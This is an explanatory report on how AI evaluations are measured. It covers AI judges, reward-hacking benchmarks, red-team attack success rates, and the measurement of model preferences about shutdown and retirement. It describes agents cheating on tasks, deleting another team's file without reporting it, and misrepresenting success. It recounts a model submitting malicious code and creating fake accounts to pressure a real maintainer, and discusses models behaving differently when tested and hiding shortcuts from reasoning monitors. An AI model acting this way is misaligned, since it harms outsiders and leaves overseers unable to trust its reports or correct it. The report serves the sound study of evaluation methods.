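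Changing the judge usually keeps the models in roughly the same order, as it did in the legal benchmark, but it can change their scores a lot. Judges can also share mistakes. One physics question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer being graded left out the pressure of the air above the water and gave about 4 million newtons instead of 28 million. All five models gave it full marks when grading without a reference solution, so a panel of them would have missed the error.

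Anyone with a physics textbook can show that this verdict was wrong. Showing that an essay was misgraded takes several independent human markers who agree, and sometimes they don't. The person who wrote an answer may also have a right to object. Under German law, examiners must not mark a defensible solution as wrong because it differs from the expected one, and Nagl found no study that had tested whether AI judges respect this. The European Union's Court of Justice has held that a score counts as an automated decision when somebody else's decision draws strongly on it. An examiner who adopts an AI judge's grade without reviewing it may therefore break the rules that limit such decisions.

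A judge's marks can change the answers that later models write, though not the answers already marked. Preference training is meant to have this effect, but how much of the change is improvement is an open question. The clearest evidence would come from training copies of one model with different judges, then having people not involved in the training compare the results.

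## Safety scores for models that respond to being tested

AI judges also decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, or whether an agent (a model that carries out a task by running commands and editing files) has cheated. The percentage of cases judged bad then becomes a safety score. The judges' faults carry over into these scores. Also, unlike the mercury in a thermometer, which rises by the same amount whether or not anyone reads the scale, a model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

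### From 25 scenarios to a cheating rate

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 safety benchmarks, on 1 December 2026. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Each rate depends on the scenarios, the definition of cheating, the grader that applies it and the method of averaging the verdicts.

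*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments and reports that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Because the scenarios give an agent chances to cheat, Gemini's 62.8% cheating rate is not the share of its everyday work that is dishonest. The rate also depends on the other agents present. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Testing the same model alone and in a team could therefore produce very different rates without either being wrong.

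Gray Swan's rule for cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. Some people would call that carelessness. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute used a different rule, under which an agent cheats if it leaves the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. By that definition, the deletion is cheating only if the task's scope or rules excluded other teams' files.

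Nobody can read every step of thousands of runs, so UK AISI had a language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and label any cheating. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. It presents its rates as lower bounds because the monitor could still miss cases. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its tool reported. This removes false alarms but can't find cheating the tool missed, and NIST warns that its figures count only what the tool detected and don't measure a model's behavior in absolute terms.

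Gray Swan averages the cheating rates from the 25 scenarios, so each counts for 4% of the score. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembles the one bad scenario would want to know which kind of model it was buying. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating in a fifth of the runs of a single scenario.

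The uncertainty is large because there are so few scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank near the top is doubtful, but even the upper end of that interval is far below 62.8%.

CheatBench, a similar test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives different figures. Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was next, at 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. On Gray Swan's list, four OpenAI models come ahead of Opus 5.5. The two organisations may have tested different versions of OpenAI's models, which could explain part of the disagreement. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, and so change the score.

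People draw much broader conclusions from these rates. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* asks whether reward hacking is coming to an end, and quotes Gray Swan's view that low-stakes cheating indicates trouble where the stakes are higher. Vaid's results give that view some support. On a new problem, though not necessarily a more dangerous one, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

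### One try or 392

Other safety scores come from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do something it should refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which they succeed. Suppose a study reports 65% for a new kind of attack and 40% for an older one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when such a gap shows that the new attack is more effective. They compare this to a drug trial that reports three-year survival of 65% on a new drug and 40% on the old one. Comparing the two drugs this way would be invalid if the 65% were actually two-year survival.

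Some red-teaming studies make a similar mistake. One reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. For the rival, its researchers took one answer to each request. For their own method they collected 392 answers, used software to pick the most promising one and counted the request as a success if that answer passed. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

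1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The same attack would therefore score 1% by one count and 98% by the other.

Chouldechova and colleagues also ran a control without any attack. They sent an older Meta model 160 unaltered requests, collected 50 answers to each, and counted a request as a success if any answer complied. The success rate was 83%. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 elaborate attack methods on the same model. The studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent power may have come from this way of counting successes.

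Gray Swan helpfully reports how many attempts its scores cover. For help with chemical and biological weapons, the score is the chance that the safeguards fail in one attempt. For prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the score is the chance of failure within 15 attempts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 94.3% on this measure. If the attempts were independent, the same system would have about a 17% chance of failing in a single attempt, which sounds much less alarming.

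The requests in a safety test may not be harmful. One study used 160 prompts meant to break AI companies' usage policies, and models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack, depending on the model. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts on political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be fine in two. The original study had concluded that OpenAI's models were especially vulnerable on politics.

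### Two equally safe systems

Even if two studies use the same requests and the same count, the judge's errors could mislead them. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each give harmful answers half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but makes different kinds of mistakes for each. The error rates below are calculated from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
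|---|---|---|
| Answers that are truly harmful | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

If α is the true rate, the average measured rate is

measured rate = (share of harmful answers flagged) × α + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − α)

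System A looks 14 points safer only because of the judge's errors. Anyone who knows both error rates for each system can solve the formula for α and recover 50%. But finding those rates requires labelling answers from every system by hand, which Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies rarely do. Error rates do differ between systems in practice. One research team found that its judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

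*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures how large these errors can be. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and used one AI judge to pick out the answers that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of those answers from 1, a plain refusal, to 5, full compliance, with 3 or more counting as harmful. By the paper's counts, 5,205 were harmless and 1,437 were harmful. (The paper prints the matching percentages the other way round, but it also reports that the ratings thin out from 1 to 5, which fits the counts.)

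The researchers then tested four other judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. On average the judges did only slightly better. The paper gives both 53% and 57% for this average.

The researchers corrected each attack success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest original rate had the lowest corrected rate. It produced up to 10,000 answers per request, so the judge had many chances to flag a harmless one by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a system that never gives a harmful answer has a 98% chance of being marked as broken at least once in 392 tries.

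This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers that the judge missed. For system B in the table, people would confirm 75% of the flagged answers, so the corrected rate would be 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%, while the true rate is 50%.

Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request almost all of them agreed on the wrong answer. Keeping only the 41 kinds of request that the judges handled best raised their accuracy to 70%. This makes the score more reliable, but it covers fewer kinds of request, and the harms left out could be the subtle ones, such as propaganda.

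The coin-toss comparison is a harsher test than ordinary use. One judge had already labelled every answer in the set harmful, so the set leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The judges were specialised and fairly old models, and stronger ones may do better. The human raters also scored a model's willingness to comply, and they counted instructions as harmful even if the instructions would not work. Counting only instructions that work would give lower rates for the same answers.

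### Newer models that attacked less

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing whether models with internet access could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and UK AISI traced 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI found that no harm resulted.

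Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the record, it began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 21% covers whole runs, many of which presumably never reached such a point, while the replays all started close to the attack.

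UK AISI also replayed the episode with other models, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often wrote that they were in a test. This raises the problem of evaluation awareness, where something in a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use, whether or not the model writes about it. The newer models may have learned to respect limits, or they may behave well when a situation looks like a test. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

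A made-up example shows why the score can't settle it. Suppose models C and D both attack in 10% of replays. Model C attacks at that rate in all circumstances. Model D responds to 80% of the replays as tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in half of the rest:

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

In real use, where nothing looks like a test, C would still attack 10% of the time and D 50% of the time.

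Test awareness can also make a score look worse. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how UK AISI edited the model's summary of events to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether attacking would be harmful, it often agreed, yet the attacks went ahead. In its reasoning, the model wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. A model that writes "this is a test" could mean that the target is simulated, which makes an attack seem harmless, or that its own conduct is being examined, which makes an attack seem unwise. These two beliefs would have opposite effects on its score.

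### Taking the measurement outside the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known precedent. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) recounts that in 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that the company's engineers had written software to detect an emissions test and change how the car ran until the test ended. The agency's notice of violation listed the signs the software used, including the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The laboratory readings were accurate because the cars really were clean during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board.

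Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. Gasser and colleagues point out that an AI model can come to behave differently when tested without anyone directing it to.

Researchers can also measure AI models in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang 2026), from the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. If a new model behaves better than its predecessor in both ordinary sessions and tests, improved training is the likely explanation. If it does better only in tests, awareness of being tested is more likely. The comparison needs similar tasks in both settings, and it would work poorly for rare events such as attacks on outsiders, which may not occur even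 once in thousands of ordinary sessions.

Another way is to replay one episode in several versions that differ only in how artificial they look. Model C's rate would stay near 10%, while model D's would climb towards 50% as the signs of a test disappeared. UK AISI's edits to the summary were roughly this kind of experiment. But nobody knows every sign that a model responds to, and a clumsy edit may add a new one. Developers could also look inside a model for activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, suppress it and see whether the attacks return. If they did, the model's awareness of being tested would probably explain the low attack rate, unless the intervention had also damaged its general caution.

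Sorting the replays by whether the model wrote that it was in a test is less informative, because the two groups may differ in other ways and a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

Good behavior in an alignment test is much harder to interpret than success in a capability test. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that a capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test has to establish whether it will misbehave. A single success proves that a model has an ability, but no number of well-behaved runs proves that it would behave well elsewhere. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models working as coding assistants in an AI lab would sabotage safety research, and whether they could tell the scenarios from real deployment. The study found no confirmed sabotage, but two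 models frequently refused to engage with some of the work. Those refusals weren't sabotage, but they don't show what the models would have done if they had taken part.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Much of the evidence about cheating and test awareness comes from the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and training can change what it writes. Mazeika told IT Brew that developers may be accidentally training models to hide from monitors, because evading the monitor can be the most efficient way to get a reward.

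If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may stop taking shortcuts, or it may only stop mentioning them. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would record the same improvement either way. Volkswagen's cars did run cleanly during emissions tests, but this model could take the shortcut while being monitored and leave it out of its reasoning.

If a developer trained a model to stop remarking on tests, the rate of stated awareness would fall, but the model might still respond to signs of a test. UK AISI's cheating monitor is somewhat better protected against this problem because it reads actions as well as reasoning. The rise in stated awareness among newer Claude models is also ambiguous, since those models may simply put more of their reasoning into words.

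### Overseeing the instruments

Gasser and colleagues propose that oversight bodies should examine the tests as well as the models, because they expect any metric to lose its meaning once developers optimise for it, as Goodhart's law predicts. Independent reviewers would regularly check whether each metric still measured what its designers intended. Regulators would use several metrics, each for one aspect of a system, instead of a single total score, and would rely on evaluators with different incentives. Every major benchmark would have a sunset clause, so it would lapse unless somebody revalidated it.

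Reviewers would look for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models with nearly the same scores, test results that differ from results in use, and test items that leak into training data. Gasser and colleagues compare the present situation to the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror. The instruments used to check the mirror before launch were badly calibrated, and nobody had made an effective independent check.

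The proposal addresses the right problem, but it has drawbacks to which Gasser and colleagues pay little attention. Replacing a benchmark makes it harder to compare scores over time. If the cheating scenarios changed in 2028, nobody could say whether that year's models cheated less than those of 2026 without running both sets for a while. The baseball site UmpScorecards had a similar problem when it changed its strike zone and could not easily compare umpires before and after. A sunset clause also gives a developer with a bad score a reason to argue that the metric has decayed.

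When an evaluation uses several metrics, somebody has to weigh them. OpenAI and Anthropic lead Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best against prompt injection. A company choosing an agent has to decide which matters more, and using a formula to decide would bring back the single total. Gasser and colleagues accept that people must make this choice, since they want metrics to discipline human judgement, not replace it.

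Independent review also conflicts with secrecy. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and every outside reviewer who sees them makes a leak slightly more likely. The work is also slow. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-Bench Pro. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. That is a good reason to have more than one evaluator, and for someone other than the developers to pay them.

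Gasser and colleagues overstate how fast metrics decay when they write that models incorporate the lessons of an evaluation while it is under way. Testing a finished model usually leaves its parameters unchanged, and any adaptation comes later, when developers use the results or the test items in training. Reviewers therefore have some time to act, and keeping test items out of training can slow the decay. Gasser and colleagues concede that no institution can yet do what they propose.

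### The three questions

Claude Opus 5.5 is among the models that cheat least on both cheating benchmarks, but its rate is 4.1% on one and 11% on the other, and the models with the closest scores differ between the two. Attack success rates depend more on how they are measured. Correcting for the judge's false alarms moved one attack from first place to last, and counting the best of 392 answers instead of a single answer can raise a success rate from 1% to 98%.

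Anyone with the record of a run can argue that a verdict of cheating was wrong, and people can find a judge's false alarms by checking it against hand-labelled answers. Missed cheating is harder to find because someone has to read the runs that the grader passed. Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment and takes reports of errors, but outsiders can't inspect its private scenarios the way OpenAI and others inspected SWE-bench. Even if every verdict in the test was right, the model could still behave badly in use, and only people who see its ordinary work can show that.

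Cameras measure a pitch's location after it has crossed the plate, but an AI agent acts during the test, and signs of the test can change what it does. Nobody has established how much this affects the newer Claude models. Their lower attack rate could reflect better training, test awareness or both. The best evidence would come from comparing the test results with records of the same models doing similar tasks for ordinary users, but few people outside the AI companies have enough of those records.

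## AI preferences measured with five different methods

Researchers who study cheating can examine what an agent did, but those who study a model's preferences usually have only its answers to questions. In this field, a preference is a pattern in a model's choices, whether or not any feeling accompanies it.

Some of these answers now have practical consequences. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to question each of its models about its retirement and the models that will follow, before retiring it, and to publish the answers. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, points out that this promise depends on measuring what a model prefers. So does the ability to end distressing conversations, which Anthropic has given to some Claude models. Other researchers want to find out whether AI systems are developing goals that conflict with people's. The published measurements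 disagree about whether models have consistent preferences.

### Coherent in one study, incoherent in another

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The model had to answer A or B. The researchers then looked for one set of utilities, or desirability scores, that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and

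P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The larger the model, the better one set of utilities fitted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak. The researchers concluded that large models have coherent value systems.

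Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used a game instead. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and its stated goal is to maximise them. But if it picks 3, it will also suffer a consequence such as deletion, graded from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earns free time. They ran each version 50 times at each of the 11 grades. Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, they judged five coherent (10.4%) and found no trade-off in 26.

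Mazeika and colleagues called a model's choices "coherent" if they fit one order of preference, while Mikaelson and colleagues used the word to mean that the model became less willing to take the points as the threat grew. A model that always takes three points is consistent, and may just be following its instructions, but it counts as having no trade-off under the second definition.

The figure is also low partly because of a strict rule. Behaviour counted as coherent only if the share of runs in which the model took the points moved in one direction across all 11 grades. Taking the points 49 times out of 50 at one grade and 50 times at the next, higher one would break an otherwise steady fall. GPT-4o went from always taking the points to never taking them as the threat of deletion grew, but Mikaelson and colleagues classed its behaviour as a weak trade-off because the pattern was unstable.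 At least eight other combinations had effects large enough for the top category but were classed as weak for the same reason.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) also used a forced choice between two outcomes, but had five models make it while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The order of 50 outcomes hardly changed (the average rank correlation between contexts was 0.96), but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another did. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none of them when it had no task. Mazeika and colleagues had found that translation, typing errors and different option labels made little difference, but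 none of those changes alters the task.

These studies used different models, outcomes and questions, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the disagreement.

### One set of outcomes, five formats

In August 2026, Hung asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes and varied only the question format. The outcomes included shutdown, deletion of the model's parameters, human oversight, repetitive work and memory between conversations. Hung used five formats and repeated each question five times.

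| Format | The model's task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Choose between two outcomes | Utility |
| Numerical ramp | Play the points game with a consequence graded in numbers | Grade at which it stops taking the points |
| Verbal ramp | Play the points game with a consequence graded in words | Grade at which it stops taking the points |
| Exchange rate | State how much of one outcome is worth another | Logarithm of the rate |
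| Self-prediction | Predict its own choice between two outcomes | Utility |

The scores are in different units, so Hung rescaled each model's scores within each format to the same average and spread.

Many answers were missing. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions, and every exchange rate from it that Hung could score was zero. Hermes, which is built on Meta's Llama, hit the length limit in 32.4% of its responses. The analysis needs a score for every combination, so Hung dropped Claude, Hermes and Llama, leaving GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude's absence matters because its developer is the one that has promised to publish its models' answers.

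### Dividing up the variation

Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as the marker, the question or the occasion, and from combinations of these sources, whereas older test theory treats all error as a single quantity.

Suppose model A minds shutdown more than oversight in every format, and model B minds oversight more. That difference belongs to the models, and it appears in the combination of model and outcome. If A and B differ this way in the forced choice but swap places in the points game, the difference appears in the combination of model, outcome and format. Hung's estimates were:

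| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Outcome and format | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model and outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model, outcome and format | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Only the rows that include the model can distinguish one model from another. The share of that variation that depends on the format is

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

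87.6% of the differences between the models changed with the format, and the other 12.4% would remain if the format changed. Noise alone would push the first figure above zero, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences, whatever the format. In these simulations the figure averaged 27.8%, and it was below 36.5% in 95% of them.

The generalisability coefficient estimates how much of the variation in the averaged scores would reappear with a fresh set of formats and repeats. Averaging over five formats divides the format's contribution by 5, and averaging over 25 answers (five formats times five repeats) divides the noise by 25:

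0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

Researchers conventionally want 0.80 before they use a measurement to decide an individual case. At 0.80, the stable part is four times the error. At 0.348, the error is 0.652/0.348, or 1.87 times the stable part. Both error terms shrink in proportion to the number of formats, so the number needed is

5 × 4 × (0.652 / 0.348) ≈ 37.5

or 38 formats. Asking the same questions more often helps much less. Ten repeats instead of five would raise the coefficient only to 0.378, but ten formats instead of five would raise it to 0.516.

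The projection assumes that new formats would differ from one another as much as these five do, and some of the five are near-duplicates. The average rankings of the 15 outcomes correlated at 0.99 between the forced choice and self-prediction and at 0.86 between the two ramps, but at 0.01 and −0.29 between the forced choice and the ramps. Adding ten more versions of the forced choice would increase agreement without showing whether it extends to other kinds of question.

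### What the 87.6% covers

Hung's main figure of 87.6% covers only the differences between models, so it does not mean that 87.6% of a model's preferences come from the question. The five models' average rankings of the outcomes were similar, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. As with the reliability of AI judges, a coefficient is low when there is little variation to detect, even if the instrument is good.

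Someone who asks how one model orders the outcomes, and doesn't care how it compares with others, should also count the variation that all the models share. By Hung's estimates, about 30% of the variation in a model's order would then survive a change of format:

(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + 0.3124 + 0.1963) ≈ 0.30

The coefficient rises to about 0.65 for five formats. The format still matters more than anything stable in the model, but the difference is smaller than the headline suggests.

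Hung also calculated a coefficient for each outcome. Only human oversight passed 0.80, at 0.894. Criticism was next at 0.769, followed by the properties of a successor model at 0.746. The high coefficient for oversight means that the formats broadly agreed on which models were more willing than others to accept it. It doesn't show whether any of the models wanted oversight.

The analysis found no stable difference between the models for four outcomes: deletion of parameters, reduced computing power, memory between conversations and leaving a distressing interaction. Three of these relate directly to Anthropic's commitments. The result could mean that the five models share the same attitude or that the formats are too noisy to detect a difference. Hung notes that it doesn't show that models are indifferent.

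### How far to trust the figures

Hung worked alone, during a short research sprint, and sent all the questions through one service on one day. Within those limits, the result is fairly sturdy. The share stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% with any one format, any one model, or the four outcomes whose ramps varied something other than intensity left out. But five models is a small number for this method. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar analysis of safety benchmarks, also with five models, that gave a coefficient of 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

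Hung had to write the favourable wording for the verbal ramp, and a reversed scale in that format would explain the negative correlations. Hung checked the scales before the run but can't rule out a reversal. Rescaling may also be a problem, because Gemini answered exactly zero to 96% of the exchange-rate questions, and rescaling gives those nearly constant answers as much weight as a format in which its answers varied.

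Different units can't fully explain the disagreement, because formats also give conflicting results when both use dollars. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes asking models the most tax they would pay in nine scenarios. Claude Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year. But when the same scenarios were posed as a referendum, Haiku voted for a $3,000 tax every time, even at a lower income.

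Hung planned a format that would measure behaviour but did not build it. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with what they chose while moving around a virtual environment, and generally found robust correlations. These two quite different methods therefore generally agreed, unlike Hung's forced choice and ramps. In a second experiment, though, changing the prompt generally changed the answers.

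### Preferences as dispositions

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that an AI system's capabilities and tendencies are dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something hit it hard enough. To measure fragility, an engineer hits glasses with increasing force and records how often they break. For an AI system, the quantity to estimate is

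p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of a behaviour v, given the conditions π and the system's own properties θ. For a capability, the conditions that matter are those that make a task harder. For a tendency, they are the incentives.

Voudouris and colleagues set out four steps: researchers define the system they are measuring, propose which conditions cause the behaviour, find a way to measure those conditions without relying on the system's performance, and then vary them and record how the probability of the behaviour changes. Defining the system is difficult. A fragile glass in a padded box rarely breaks, so a tester has to say whether the subject is the glass alone or the glass and its box. A study of a model's preferences has to say whether its subject is the network as first trained or the assistant the developer later made from it. Hung hoped to test this by comparing Llama with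 Hermes, which start from the same parameters and differ only in later training. Their preferences correlated at only 0.05, but Hermes's answers were too noisy to support a conclusion.

On this account, the format is one of the conditions, so its effects should follow a pattern. If the points game offered 300 points instead of 3, the grade at which a model stops taking the points should rise. Answers collected under several conditions should also help to predict answers under a new one. Hung's formats differ in several ways, including the reward, the wording and the kind of answer, so the study measures how large the format's effect is but can't identify which difference causes it.

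The account also casts doubt on averaging 38 formats. Voudouris and colleagues imagine someone with no theory of heat who dips eight objects into a cup of tea, including marked tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight react, so the person records the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would raise the number, but the number also depends on which objects were used. An average over 38 formats could likewise be highly repeatable and still depend on which formats were chosen.

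### Preferences made by the question

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson (2026) argues that instruments "help constitute what is observed" and that a prompt is an intervention, so no neutral way of asking exists. Johnson draws an analogy with Bell's theorem in physics, which rules out the simplest explanation of certain measurements on pairs of particles, that each particle was already carrying its result. Johnson argues that a language model likewise contains no hidden answers before it is asked a question. In one of the thesis's examples, Google's LaMDA gave divergent answers to questions about family whose wording differed only in the use of "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

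If Johnson is right, there is no single order of preferences for different formats to converge on. Formats should agree when they set up similar situations, and Hung's did. Researchers would then do better to report the spread of answers than an average, and Johnson recommends describing distributions instead of giving single verdicts.

The analogy with physics is weaker than the rest of the argument. Before anyone types a prompt, the model's parameters already fix the probability of every answer to every possible prompt. The model has a settled tendency to answer each wording of "Would you mind being shut down?" in certain ways, even though it has no stored answer to the question. Voudouris and colleagues would call that tendency a disposition. Both accounts are therefore compatible with each answer coming from the model and the question together. They differ on whether the answers to different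 questions have enough in common to count as one preference belonging to the model.

Researchers could test this by using a model's answers in four formats to predict its answers in a fifth, then checking whether this works better than assuming that it answers as other models do. Hung's results suggest that the improvement would be small for most of the 15 outcomes, as one would expect on Johnson's view, but substantial for human oversight. Nobody has yet tried predicting the answers from the features of the format, which is the test that Voudouris and colleagues would care about most.

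### Why disagreement doesn't mean there is nothing there

Early thermometers gave different readings of a real temperature but the same order from cold to hot, whereas Hung's forced choice and ramps gave unrelated orders.

A better reason for caution is that the formats may measure different things, each of them real. The forced choice measures which outcome a model would pick when nothing else is at stake. The ramps measure how bad an outcome has to be before the model gives up points it has been told to collect. A model could have stable tendencies of both kinds that don't match, just as someone who ranks a noisy office as worse than a long commute may still accept the noisy office when the pay is good. People's stated choices also shift with how a question is framed, and few would conclude that people have no preferences.

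Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. So the choices correspond to something inside the network. But they calculated those utilities from the forced choices, so the finding doesn't show that the same internal activity guides the model in the points game.

### The three questions

Most of the differences that Hung found between models would not hold in a different format. The models' relative willingness to accept human oversight would hold, and their shared ranking of outcomes would hold to a lesser degree. Within the forced-choice format, a model's broad ranking of outcomes is stable across contexts, but the rates at which it trades one outcome for another are not.

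Hung's repository includes every raw response, so others can check whether a score correctly records a model's answers. It is much harder to check whether the score correctly describes the model's preferences. If a model says in an interview that it doesn't mind retirement but gives up points in a game to avoid it, no third measurement can settle which result is right. Outsiders can at least put their own questions to a model while it is available. Once the developer retires it, they usually have to rely on the interview the developer chose to conduct.

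Asking a model a question leaves its parameters unchanged, but the answer would not exist without the question. The measurements could also change later models. Mazeika and colleagues have already trained a model to make choices more like those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias. A developer embarrassed by a model's answers about shutdown could use the same method on it. The next interview would then record calmer answers, but the interview alone could not show whether anything else about the model had changed.

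## Proposed limits on AI defined by how well it predicts text

Hung's study shows how much a model's answers depend on the way a researcher asks. Developers also record how well each model predicts text it has not seen, a measurement that involves no questions. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies use this measurement to agree on limits to how capable they make their models.

### How perplexity works

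Researchers call the figure perplexity. Suppose a model reads the start of a sentence and, for each of the next three words, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The words that actually follow had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the model gave the whole sequence a probability of 1/64. Perplexity turns this into a typical figure per word:

perplexity = (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

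The model's perplexity was 4, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Developers usually publish the natural logarithm of this score, called log-perplexity, which here is about 1.39. Log-perplexity is the loss that falls smoothly as models grow.

Perplexity depends on the text. If the same model gave three less predictable words probabilities of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, its perplexity would be 16. A computer program full of repeated names is easier to predict than a novel, and a model trained mostly on novels will predict the program less accurately than one trained on code.

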